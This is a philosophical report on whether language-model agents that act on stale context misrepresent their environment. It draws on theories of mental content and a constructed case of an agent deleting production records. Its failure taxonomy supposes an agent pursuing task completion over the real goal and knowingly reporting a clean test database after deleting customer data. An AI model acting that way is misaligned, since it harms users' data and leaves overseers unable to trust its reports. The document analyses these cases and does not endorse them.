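# Systematic errors of language-model agents as evidence that they misrepresent their environment

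## The argument from error and how language-model agents see their surroundings

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly takes actions, such as issuing commands or clicking, and receives the results as text or images. These agents edit code, book appointments and maintain records, and they sometimes act as though a file or booking were unchanged after it has changed. Many philosophers hold that a state of a system represents the world only if it can misrepresent it. On that view, the agents' mistakes are evidence about whether they have any states that represent their surroundings, and whether such states are beliefs.

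In a constructed example, a developer asks an agent to clear leftover records out of a project's test database. The agent opens the configuration file and finds the test database named there. A few minutes later, a colleague changes the file to name the production database, which holds live customer records, and nobody tells the agent. The agent then runs the project's clean-up script. The script reads the database name from the configuration file each time it starts, so it connects to production and deletes customer records. The agent tells the developer that the test database is clean.

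The agent did not misread anything, and its command was right for the project as the agent had found it. The command did not contain either database's name, so the agent did not simply paste an old name into the wrong place. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) built a very similar working example in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. Their agent read a shop's configuration file, which set free shipping for orders of 100 or more. An edit the agent did not see then lowered the threshold to 50, and the agent answered that an order of 60 did not qualify.

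### The agent loop

The model only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the model's actions and selects what reaches it. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) gives four conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for something to be a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface through which the model can perceive and alter an environment; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions.

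*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for its next output. At the start, the context contains instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the current working folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output (the tool result) to the end of the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a final message.

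In the database example, an early cycle adds a few lines of the configuration file to the context, including the test database's name. Ten cycles later, those lines are still there unchanged, followed by everything added since.

No step in this cycle rereads the file. Codex's engineers keep the old context as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, which a change to an early line would prevent. Where possible, even when the harness detects a change, such as a move to another working folder, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the older one as it was. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation, but a summary of an outdated line is still outdated. A value the agent has read therefore stays as it was until the agent rereads the source or the harness adds a notice of the change.

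Liu and colleagues call tool results snapshots and give an exact condition for when one has gone stale. Let *o* be the result of reading a resource *R* at some step, and let *C*(*j*) be the context at a later step *j*. Then *o* is stale at *j* if

*o* ∈ *C*(*j*) and *o* ≠ read(*R*, *j*),

that is, if the old result is still in the context and differs from what a fresh reading would return. A stale value, accordingly, is one that was true when the agent observed it and that something has since replaced. An unseen change is an alteration of the environment that happens after the agent observed it and before the agent acts, and that nothing in the agent's context reveals.

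Establishing that an agent did not see a change takes some care. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) build test environments that change in the middle of a task. Their paper, *EnvOS*, separates three events that are easy to confuse: the application serves a page, the harness delivers that page to the model, and the model takes it in. Logs can show whether the first two happened, but the third has to be inferred from what the agent does next. The claim that "the agent saw the old value" is therefore slightly stronger than any log supports.

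Some harnesses do more than append. According to Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness can insert a note that a file the model read earlier has changed on disk. According to Anthropic's reference page for the tools, the model can edit a file that has changed since it last read it only if the passage to be replaced matches the current text exactly and unambiguously. Otherwise, the model has to read the file again. The page describes this check for edits, which do not include running a clean-up script. The constructed example assumes a harness that gave no note.

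### Content, correctness and belief

The content of a state is what the state presents as true. In an example from Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), John judges that the sun is bright. The content of his judgement is that the sun is bright, which can be true or false. Content thus fixes a state's correctness conditions, the circumstances under which the state is correct. A state misrepresents something when its content is false of that thing. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of scrub jays that are misled about where their food caches are.

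For the agent, the obvious candidate for a misrepresentation is the content that the configuration file names the test database. This was true when the agent read the file and false when the script ran, although nothing in the agent had changed in between. The lines stored in the context are still an accurate record of what the file contained when the agent read it, even after the colleague's edit. The error arises only when the agent treats those lines as describing the file now, which is how Liu and colleagues define the failure. So if there is a misrepresentation here, it lies in how the agent uses the transcript, and the transcript itself may contain no false sentence.

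Belief is a narrower notion than content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual definition, the attitude we have when we take something to be the case or regard it as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) says most theorists agree on what beliefs do. Evidence typically produces and revises a belief, and the believer then takes the belief as given when reasoning and acts in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Following Mandelbaum and Ballarini, "belief" from here on means a state that takes something to be so, responds to evidence, and guides action together with goals and other beliefs.

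Engineers already use the word "belief" freely. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, define a software agent as out of sync when it has missed an update, when its "belief state" differs from the state of the world, or when work based on that belief state fails to achieve what was intended. To create such cases, they roll a function in a code repository back through its history until the tests fail, and use the outdated code as the belief state. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, have an agent keep a list of fields, such as the location of an object or whether a door is locked, and measure the share of stored values that match the true ones at the end. In both studies, "belief" is the experimenters' label for a stored item, which leaves open whether anything in the agent plays the role that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe.

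### The five premises

The argument from error runs as follows.

1. A state is about the environment only if it can be wrong about the environment.
2. Some errors of language-model agents are patterned: the wrong act is the one that would have been right if things were as the agent last observed or assumed them to be.
3. These errors yield to evidence.
4. The best explanation of errors that are patterned and yield to evidence is a state that guides the agent's actions and has false content about the environment.
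5. A state with that role is a belief, or close to one.

Premises 1 and 5 are philosophical, and no experiment on agents could establish either. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Premise 4 is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends both on experiments that weaken the rival explanations and on a philosophical account of what counts as content about the environment.

Premise 1 has wide support. Martínez counts room for misrepresentation among the widely agreed constraints on a theory of representation, though theories differ over how error is possible. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts representation with information, meaning whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history. Information in this sense is always true, and even a rock carries it, though a rock is never mistaken. Yetman (2025) dissents in *Representation in large language models*,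 which does not include the possibility of error among four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent some feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing the behaviour.

Much of the argument survives even if Yetman is right. Showing that an agent has a state with false content about a file also shows that the state is about the file, whether or not every representation must be capable of error. The role of premise 1 is to give a reason for looking at mistakes. An agent that gets the file right may only be responding to something correlated with the file, but false content cannot be mere information, because information is never false.

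An error is systematic, in the sense of premise 2, if one can predict its form from what the agent last observed or assumed, beyond what random variation explains. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines one such case, the stale action, which is valid on the screen the agent saw but invalid on the screen where it is executed. Liu and colleagues provide initial evidence of systematic error, since many of the wrong answers they traced matched the replaced value. A test run can be compared with a matched control, which is identical except that the environment did not change. If the agent issues the same command in both runs, and the command is right in the control and wrong in the test, then the unseen change accounts for the error.

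Very simple systems can also produce this evidence, though. When nothing reveals the change, the test run and the control have identical contexts, so any system whose output depends on its context will tend to do the same thing in both. An ordinary program that copied the database name into a variable at start-up would show the pattern perfectly. Few people would say that the variable has a belief, and some would deny that it represents anything.

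The argument therefore depends largely on premise 3. An error is correctable if it stops, in the appropriate way, when the agent receives evidence against the false content. Suppose the agent rereads the configuration file, finds the production database named there, and then holds back the clean-up script while continuing work that does not touch the database. This response is appropriate because it fits the content of what the agent read. An agent that abandons the whole task after any warning also stops making the error, but it would have responded the same way whatever the warning concerned. The program with the stored variable does neither unless someone has written the check into it. Song and Cai stress that more reasoning cannot replace the missing evidence, which has to come from the environment. In one set of runs by Liu and colleagues, agents that reread the file after an alert went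 on to answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases.

To support premise 4, an experimenter has to rule out several other explanations of an agent's errors: random slips, ignorance, copying of text, deference to the user, and false reports by an agent that has the facts right. Yetman's discussion suggests one more, which is that the agent has true content but uses it badly. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round can get lost just as reliably as one with a bad map. The premise also requires what this report will call world-directed content, meaning content about the environment itself, such as the file or the booking, rather than about the text that described it. Yetman's case for representation in language models leaves open whether the models represent features of the world or only features of text, so a reader could accept it in full and still reject premise 4.

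### Misrepresentation and belief as separate conclusions

Premises 1 to 4 lead to the modest conclusion that some agents misrepresent their environment. Premise 5 adds the stronger conclusion that they have false beliefs about it. One can consistently accept the first conclusion and reject the second. The philosopher Fred Dretske takes a similar position on certain marine bacteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field and so guide them down, in the northern hemisphere, towards water with little oxygen. Dretske counts the magnets as a representational system but denies that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, which he thinks require an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regards exactly how rich the set must be as a matter of terminology.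 If he is right, part of the dispute over premise 5 is about where to draw the line for belief, and further facts about agents will not settle that part.

The order of the two conclusions depends on the theory of belief. Representationalists take a belief to be an inner representation that plays a certain role, so for them the modest conclusion is a step towards the strong one. For dispositionalists, the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what matters, and the inner workings are incidental. On their account, an agent believes that the file names the test database if it is generally disposed to act as though it does, so the belief doesn't require the inner state in premise 4.

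*AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of such theories and concludes that many imply that language agents can have beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini more cautiously suggest that if the representational capacities of large language models prove complex enough, these systems might count as believers on more theories than philosophers once supposed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), however, warns that the beliefs of language models are far less stable than those of people or animals. Changes in context easily alter them, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

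That instability also makes premise 3 harder to test. When a new tool result changes what the agent does, the agent may be responding to evidence about the file, or it may be following the most recent text. A test can distinguish the two only if the later text is less reliable about the file than the earlier one.

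## Why a representation must be able to be wrong

The usual defence of premise 1, that a representation must be able to be wrong, starts from a kind of meaning that leaves no room for error. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire because, given the right background conditions, there would be no smoke without fire. Philosophers call this natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes it from non-natural meaning, which words and road signs have.

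Dretske gave a strict definition of a closely related notion, which he called indication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets it out, an event of type *R* indicates a state of affairs of type *C* when

P(*C* | *R*) = 1,

provided that certain background conditions hold. One of his examples is a doorbell. If the bells in a neighbourhood ring only when a visitor presses them, the ringing indicates that someone is at the door. Suppose people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to set them off. The ringing then no longer indicates a visitor. It doesn't indicate one falsely; it has simply stopped indicating one. A resident who opens the door to a squirrel has made a mistake, but the bell has not.

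Many writers prefer a weaker notion of information. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018), *R* carries correlational information about *C* if *R* raises the probability of *C*. Information in this sense cannot be false either. If nine in ten doorbell rings come from visitors, a ring raises the probability of a visitor, even when a squirrel caused it. On either notion, a theory that explains how states can be false has to add something to information.

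### The disjunction problem

On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes states of its type. Suppose a person has an inner state that horses normally cause, and on a dark night a cow causes it. We would normally say the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. On this theory, however, the state also represents cows on dark nights, because one of them caused it. The state means "horse or cow on a dark night", which is true of the cow, so the person has made no mistake. The theory leaves no room for any error, because whatever causes the state becomes part of its content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1987, and it is now known as the disjunction problem.

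Statistics don't help. One might propose that a state means whatever it correlates with most strongly, but for any two conditions

P(*C*₁ or *C*₂ | *R*) ≥ P(*C*₁ | *R*),

so, as Shea points out, the disjunction is always at least as probable as either condition alone. Nor does the problem arise only with mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott has made no error, but the crude theory implies that his thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

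The database agent from the constructed example has a version of this problem that concerns time. Its state might mean that the configuration file names the test database. It might instead mean that the file either names the test database now or did when the agent last read it. On the second reading, the state was true throughout, and the agent that deleted the customer records was unlucky but not mistaken about the file. The errors that premise 2 describes count as misrepresentations only if something rules out the second reading.

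The disjunction problem also gives the main argument for premise 1. If a state means *cat* and nothing else, then applying it to a dog must be a mistake. If no application would be a mistake, nothing limits what the state is about. This argument seems sound for contingent matters, such as what a file contains. It doesn't extend to necessary truths, since a belief that two and two make four is about something and could not be false.

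### Five accounts of a frog's mistake

Philosophers have tried several ways to limit a representation's content, and many have used the example of a frog catching flies. In Shea's simplified version, a cell in the frog's retina fires when something small, dark and moving passes, and this firing, *R*, makes the tongue dart to a particular location. The passing thing is usually a fly, but an experimenter can produce the same response with a dark pellet on a fine wire. Depending on what *R* represents, the frog has either mistaken the pellet for food or correctly registered a small, dark, moving thing.

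Dretske proposes that *R* represents what it has the function of indicating. A state acquires such a function when some process recruits it to cause a movement because of what it indicates. A state can fail to perform its function, so after recruitment *R* can occur without the thing it should indicate, and it is then false. But it is hard to say what the function is. *R* helped frogs by indicating flies, but it did this by indicating small dark moving things, which include the pellet. Dretske saw the same difficulty in the magnetic bacteria. Luring them upwards with a bar magnet fools them if their magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but not if the function is to indicate magnetic north.

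In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing has no fixed list of nearer cues that its state could mean instead. This answer does not cover a frog with an innate reflex, and in 1988 Dretske stopped requiring learning for content as such, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list of cues is eventually complete. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) rejects Dretske's combination of correlation and function altogether, but holds that parts of its failure point towards a better theory.

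Ruth Millikan starts from the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the prey-catching system. Past systems of this type helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped, so *R* means that there is frog food at that place. *R* is false of the pellet because the pellet is not food. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm. The call is true when running into the trees would help the monkeys survive.

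Critics say that this makes content too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so *R* might have to mean uninfected food with no crow around. Paul Pietroski's objection uses invented creatures, the kimu, who climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing red things there. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, so natural selection preserves the habit. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means that a place is free of snorf, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by them. Millikan accepts this consequence and replies that a state need not represent the property that causes it.

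Karen Neander takes the opposite view. She argues that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, and that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity the system never had. The frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value, so *R* means something small, dark and moving, and it is true of the pellet. On this account frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander's account fits the way scientists explain frog vision, but Shea objects that it explains failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark specks that are not flies will do badly, even though on Neander's account it perceives all of them correctly.

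Fodor wanted a theory without biological functions, so he proposed asymmetric dependence. Cows cause the horse-state only because horses do, so cows would stop causing it if horses did, but horses would still cause it if cows didn't. The state means the cause on which the others depend, and it is false when one of the dependent causes produces it. For the frog, this seems to imply that *R* means a small dark moving thing. If flies turned white, pellets would still trigger *R*, but if the eye stopped responding to small dark moving things, the frog would miss flies too. *R* would then not be false when a pellet triggered it. The theory also refers to an "intact" perceiver, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this brings back the notion of proper functioning that Fodor hoped to avoid.

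Shea ties content to the explanation of behaviour, with correct representation explaining success and misrepresentation explaining failure. Success means achieving an outcome that the system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. An object's being small and dark doesn't make it nourishing to a frog, so it doesn't help explain why the tongue dart persisted. *R* means roughly that there is something "flyish" at the location, and Shea accepts that nothing settles whether this means a fly or a flying nutritious object. *R* is false when the object is a pellet, even though every part of the frog is working as it evolved to. False content can also explain the particular way behaviour fails. For example, a man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is misses his train by nearly fifteen minutes.

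Christopher Peacocke describes a case in which a false representation seems to explain success. A creature takes a predator thirty feet away to be only twenty feet away, runs faster as a result and survives more often. Shea replies that if the state only drives this flight, nothing fixes its content at twenty feet, and it means thirty feet and is true. Peacocke's case works only if the creature also uses the state for something else, such as aiming a stone, and this second use fixes the content independently. This exception may matter more for language models than for frogs, because a model can use what it has read in a file to run a command, answer a question and write a report.

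All five accounts allow the frog to be wrong about something, so they share premise 1. None of them requires the frog to notice its own mistake. Millikan and Shea count the snap at the pellet as an error, Neander doesn't, Fodor's test seems not to, and on Dretske's account the answer is unclear. This disagreement has lasted, and the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem. Its author disagrees and thinks these theories made important progress.

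The database agent resembles the healthy frog with the pellet more than the frog with the damaged brain, because nothing inside it malfunctioned. On a view like Millikan's or Shea's, its state is false if the past success of acting on such states has depended on what files contained at the time. On a view like Neander's, one might say that the agent can respond only to what it has read, and that it registered this correctly. Neander proposes her account for perception, so this extension is rough. Anyone who treats stale values as misrepresentations therefore sides with theories that tie content to success.

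### What could set the standard for a language model

Unlike the frog, language models have no evolutionary history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that they will be hard to account for with a theory that grounds content in evolutionary history alone. It uses the example of Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If Swampman can have thoughts, content may not need the right origin, and could arise from learning, design or a state's role in the system.

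Shea thinks simple systems need some history, though it can be very recent. He compares a machine that catches moving objects with one that reliably grazes them with the edge of its hand. If both came about by chance a moment ago, nothing makes the second a failed catcher rather than a successful grazer. Once feedback begins to shape what a system does, some outcomes count as successes and others as failures. Several kinds of feedback shape a language model's weights, the lasting parameters of the network, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) locates content in the activations, the temporary patterns that arise as the network processes an input. The standard for success would then come from training and apply to short-lived states that arise long afterwards.

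Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), this stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. True continuations are often probable, but when a probable one is false, pretraining does not treat it as an error. Truth is a by-product of pretraining, much as the heart's thumping is a by-product of natural selection favouring hearts that pump. By this standard, the agent's final message that the test database is clean was correct if such transcripts usually end that way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly describes the internal states of language models as encoding the statistical structure of their training text, though it does not try to prove that the models lack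 representations.

The 2025 paper on structural correspondences argues that fine-tuning, unlike earlier training, tends to select against false or incoherent outputs because they are false or incoherent. That is the right kind of standard for judging whether a representation is wrong, although people giving feedback can penalise only the falsehoods they notice.

Reinforcement learning on tasks can make the environment itself help determine what an agent's state represents. Suppose developers train an agent on clean-up jobs like the one in the example, and a program checks the databases after each run and gives a reward if the right records are gone. Suppose also that no file ever changes during a training run. Then "the file names the test database now" and "the file named it when last read" are true on exactly the same occasions. Fodor objected, in a case about flies and small dark things,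 that selection cannot favour one of two properties that always occur together. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, so it can distinguish them if only one causes the success. The clean-up script reads the file when it starts, so what the file names at that moment determines which records the script deletes and whether the agent earns the reward. What the file named earlier matters only because it has stayed the same. On Shea's account, the state therefore represents what the file names now, so an unseen change makes it false.

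The argument depends on how the reward works. If a grader reads only the transcript, the agent is rewarded for a transcript that looks right, and the state of the database does not directly affect the reward. It is also unclear which stage of training should count. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that pretraining and tuning optimise different objectives, and that it is uncertain whether learning from examples in the context stabilises anything in the relevant sense. Harding adds that selection also operates on populations of models, since people soon abandon the less successful ones.

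A further difficulty is that this configuration file never appeared in training. Papineau's theory of desire has a similar problem with desires that nobody has had before, because they have no history of selection. One possible answer is that training might shape a general way of using what files contain, which would also cover new files. Evolution similarly shaped a general mapping from honeybees' dances to places, so a dance can specify a distance that no earlier dance did. Whether training has shaped such a general ability in a given agent is an empirical question, and a collection of narrow habits would not be enough.

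The designer's purpose gives the easiest standard. Developers build coding agents to act on files as they are, so an agent that acts on an old version has done something wrong by the developers' standard. But the content of this standard comes from the developers' own thoughts. Shea includes design among the sources of function but sets it aside because he wants to explain where content comes from in the first place. Design also doesn't support the argument from error, because it doesn't separate the agent from the ordinary program that copied the database name into a variable. That program has a designer too, so its variable would be false in the same sense as the agent's state. Task-based reinforcement learning is a better candidate because it could give the agent a standard that the variable lacks.

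### Possible error and observed error

Premise 1 requires only that error be possible. A system that has never made a mistake can still satisfy it, if its state would be false in some circumstances. So an agent's completing a thousand tasks without error is not, alone, a reason to deny that it represents anything.

The claim that an observed error is evidence of false content is a separate one, and premise 1 does not imply it. Let *E* be the agent's wrong act and *H* the hypothesis that a state with false content guided it. Then *E* supports *H* only if

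P(*E* | *H*) > P(*E* | not-*H*).

If an agent would have been just as likely to act wrongly without misrepresenting anything, the wrong act is not evidence of misrepresentation, however serious its consequences. Calling the act an error also assumes a standard of correctness. Neander and Millikan can watch the same frog snap at a pellet and disagree about whether it made an error. An experimenter who wants to use an agent's errors as evidence therefore has to justify the standard by something other than the errors, such as how the agent was trained.

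Failures can show what an agent is responding to when successes can't. When a frog catches a fly, the fly is also food and a small dark thing, so the catch doesn't show which of these the frog responded to. Only unusual cases separate them. Pietroski's red flag among the snorf is a test of this kind, and so is an unseen change to a file, which makes the file's current contents differ from its earlier ones. Even then, the behaviour shows only what the agent is responding to, and we need a theory of content to decide whether the response was a mistake.

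### Harding's three criteria and Yetman's objection

Harding offers a way to look for misrepresentation inside a model. Take a system performing a task, which Harding treats as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. For an input *s*, some part of the network produces a pattern of numbers, the activation *h*(*s*), and later layers turn this into an output. On Harding's proposal, the activations represent a property *Z* if they meet three criteria:

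1. Information: they bear information about *Z*.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation to misrepresent *Z* for some input.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient conditions.

The tests rely on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict *Z* on inputs outside its training set, the first criterion holds. For the second, the experimenter alters *h*(*s*) so that probes become less certain about *Z*, while their readings of other properties stay roughly the same. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. For misrepresentation, the alteration moves the probes' readings towards the truth. Write *p* for the true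 distribution over values of *Z*, *g* for a probe, *a* for the alteration and *D* for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The alteration must satisfy

*D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*(*s*)))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read the activation. If the output then improves, *h*(*s*) misrepresented *Z*.

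Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, wrongly judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would alter the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. The third criterion requires only that error be possible, whereas this test checks whether an actual error in representation explains a particular wrong output.

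The test needs an adjustment before it can apply to unseen changes, because Harding assumes that each input has its own true value of *Z*. When a change is unseen, the test run and its matched control have the same input, but the file has changed only in the test run. The true value must therefore depend on the state of the environment as well as on the input. The adjusted test makes the distinctive prediction that moving the activation from "test database" to "production database" should make the agent behave better in the run where the file has changed and worse in the control.

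Yetman accepts close relatives of the first two criteria but drops the third. Harding, like Shea, includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. Yetman argues that the way a system uses a representation matters as much as its accuracy, since someone can get lost with a good map of Toronto by holding it the wrong way round. He adds the example of a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. He concludes that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure, and that a list of criteria for identifying representations can leave misrepresentation out. Harding could answer that the map is accurate for the task of highway driving. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to single tasks, because having a map should help to explain a person's ability to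 get from any point in the city to any other. In a footnote, he mentions that knowledge represents but cannot be false.

These arguments weaken the link between misrepresentation and failure more than they weaken premise 1. The map with the wrong side streets is a misrepresentation, and the example would make no sense if maps could not be false. The point about knowledge is also weaker than it looks, since on many accounts the state that counts as knowledge would have been a false belief if the facts had been different. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) drops the criterion for a milder reason, which is that it is redundant for the paper's purposes. The paper's own criteria already allow for error, since they include accuracy, and one of its tests checks whether a model's behaviour degrades as the belief becomes less accurate.

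Yetman's conditions also don't solve the disjunction problem. The frog's *R* carries information about flies and about small dark things, the frog can exploit both kinds of information, and *R* helps to cause robust behaviour towards both flies and small dark things. The conditions may well establish that *R* is a representation, but they don't determine whether the pellet makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content, and Yetman answers only the first. The argument from error also needs an answer to the second, because whether the database agent was wrong depends on whether its state was about the file as it is or the file as it was.

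## Misrepresentation, ignorance, random slips and false reports

One deletion of customer records is weak evidence of its cause. An agent working from the old contents of the configuration file would run the clean-up script, but so might an agent that never opened the file, or one that read the new contents and ran the script anyway. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues point out in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) that failed software tests are just as ambiguous. An edit can fail a test because the agent never read a fact it needed, or because it relied on an outdated reading. They generated 300 artificial logs in sets of three, where each log in a set had a different cause of failure. Up to the failure, the three logs in a set contained the same number of events of each type.

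An experimenter can tell the causes apart only by rerunning the task and changing one thing at a time. The table lists seven ways an agent can fail, each with a version of the database example and the behaviour that would point to that failure.

| Failure | Version of the database example | Behavioural mark |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The agent takes the file to name the test database, as it did earlier. | The act depends on what the file used to contain, and the error stops when the agent learns the new contents. |
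| Missing content | The agent never opens the file and runs the script anyway. | The file's earlier contents make no difference to the act. |
| Random slip | The agent means to run a harmless check and issues the wrong command. | Runs from the same context usually end differently. |
| Broken link from content to action | The agent has read that the file names production, and runs the script all the same. | The agent answers questions about the file correctly but acts as if it had them wrong. |
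| A goal other than the one assumed | The agent is trying to get the job marked as finished, whatever happens to the records. | Better information leaves the act unchanged, but a different criterion for success changes it. |
| Deference to an instruction | The agent has read that the file names production, but the developer insists that it is safe to proceed. | The error disappears when the developer's message does, with the same evidence about the file. |
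| False report | The agent knows that it has deleted production records and tells the developer that the test database is clean. | The agent's other acts fit the truth. For example, it looks for a backup of the customer records. |

A false report can explain the message to the developer but not the deletion, which needs its own cause. Other failures can also occur together, and one can be mistaken for another. Suppose the agent knows that the file now names production but wrongly assumes that the script always connects to the test database. Telling the agent what the file says won't stop it, so an experimenter who tried only that might diagnose a broken link when the agent actually has false content about the script.

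Deference also differs from being persuaded. A persuaded agent accepts the developer's word over its own reading and so acquires false content from testimony, whereas a deferring agent goes ahead without accepting what the developer said. A second task that depends on the same file but is set by someone else would distinguish them, because only the persuaded agent would go on treating the file as naming the test database.

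### How common some of these failures are

A wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the right information. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues separate questions whose answers are not stored in a model's parameters from questions the model gets wrong despite knowing the answer. They found many errors of the second kind across models and datasets.

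Acting too early may be the more frequent problem with agents. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent has to establish certain facts before it acts. In the tasks that called for a single action, agents acted before they had all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted. When agents acted with the evidence complete, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93.2% of the time, and the tenth 83.3%. Agents in these tasks therefore fairly rarely failed to act correctly on the evidence once they had retrieved all of it. Lin and colleagues caution that a log of what an agent retrieved does not establish what it relied on.

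They also ran a test that bears on deference, making a decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks. Three of the combinations still took the action in 23, 20 and 23 of them. In another version, the person making the request said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. The numbers then fell to 6, 10 and 6, whereas simple deference would have raised them. The assurance may have drawn the agents' attention to the missing record or made them suspicious. We therefore can't assume that an agent was deferring whenever it does something wrong after a user has encouraged it.

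### Systematic error as a comparison

Matched controls show whether a change the agent didn't see accounts for its error. The error is systematic only if the agent also gives the value from before the change much more often than other wrong values, and more often than habit would explain.

The deletion can't show this, because the script either deletes the customer records or doesn't. In an invented variant, the agent has to type the name of one of four databases into its command: test, staging, backup or production. The file contains "test" when the agent reads it, and a colleague then changes it to "production". The agent types a wrong name in all 20 runs, choosing "test" 18 times, "staging" once and "backup" once. In 20 matched controls, where the file doesn't change, it correctly types "test" 18 times. The "staging" and "backup" answers look like slips that occur whether or not the file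 changes.

Now compare two hypotheses about which wrong name the agent will give when it errs. On the stale-state hypothesis, the agent is working from the old value, so "test" has a probability of 0.9 and the other two wrong names 0.05 each. On the hypothesis of uniform noise, each has a probability of one third. If the runs are independent, the ratio of the likelihoods is

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.05²) / (1/3)²⁰ ≈ 1,300,000.

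The errors favour the stale-state hypothesis by about 1.3 million to one. Someone who previously thought noise a thousand times more likely should now think the stale state about 1,300 times more likely. The figure of 0.9 matches the data suspiciously well, but using 0.7 for the old value and 0.15 for each of the others still gives a ratio of about 130,000 to one.

Uniform noise is a weak opponent, though. Perhaps the agent tends to type "test" whenever it is unsure, because so many projects have a database with that name. If this habit gives "test" a probability of 0.8 and the other wrong names 0.1 each, the ratio drops to

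(0.9/0.8)¹⁸ × (0.05/0.1)² ≈ 2.1,

which is hardly evidence at all. An agent that had never read the file would show the same habit, so extra runs without the reading would measure it. The experimenter can also vary which name the file starts with. An agent with the habit will go on typing "test" when the file used to name "staging", and an agent working from the old value will type "staging".

The pattern of errors is strong evidence against noise, but it does not distinguish misrepresentation from copying. If the agent simply reproduces the last database name in its context, with the same rate of slips, then "test" again has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05. The likelihood ratio between this hypothesis and the stale-state hypothesis is therefore exactly one. More errors of the same kind would not change the ratio, and neither would varying the starting name, because the copied name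 would vary too.

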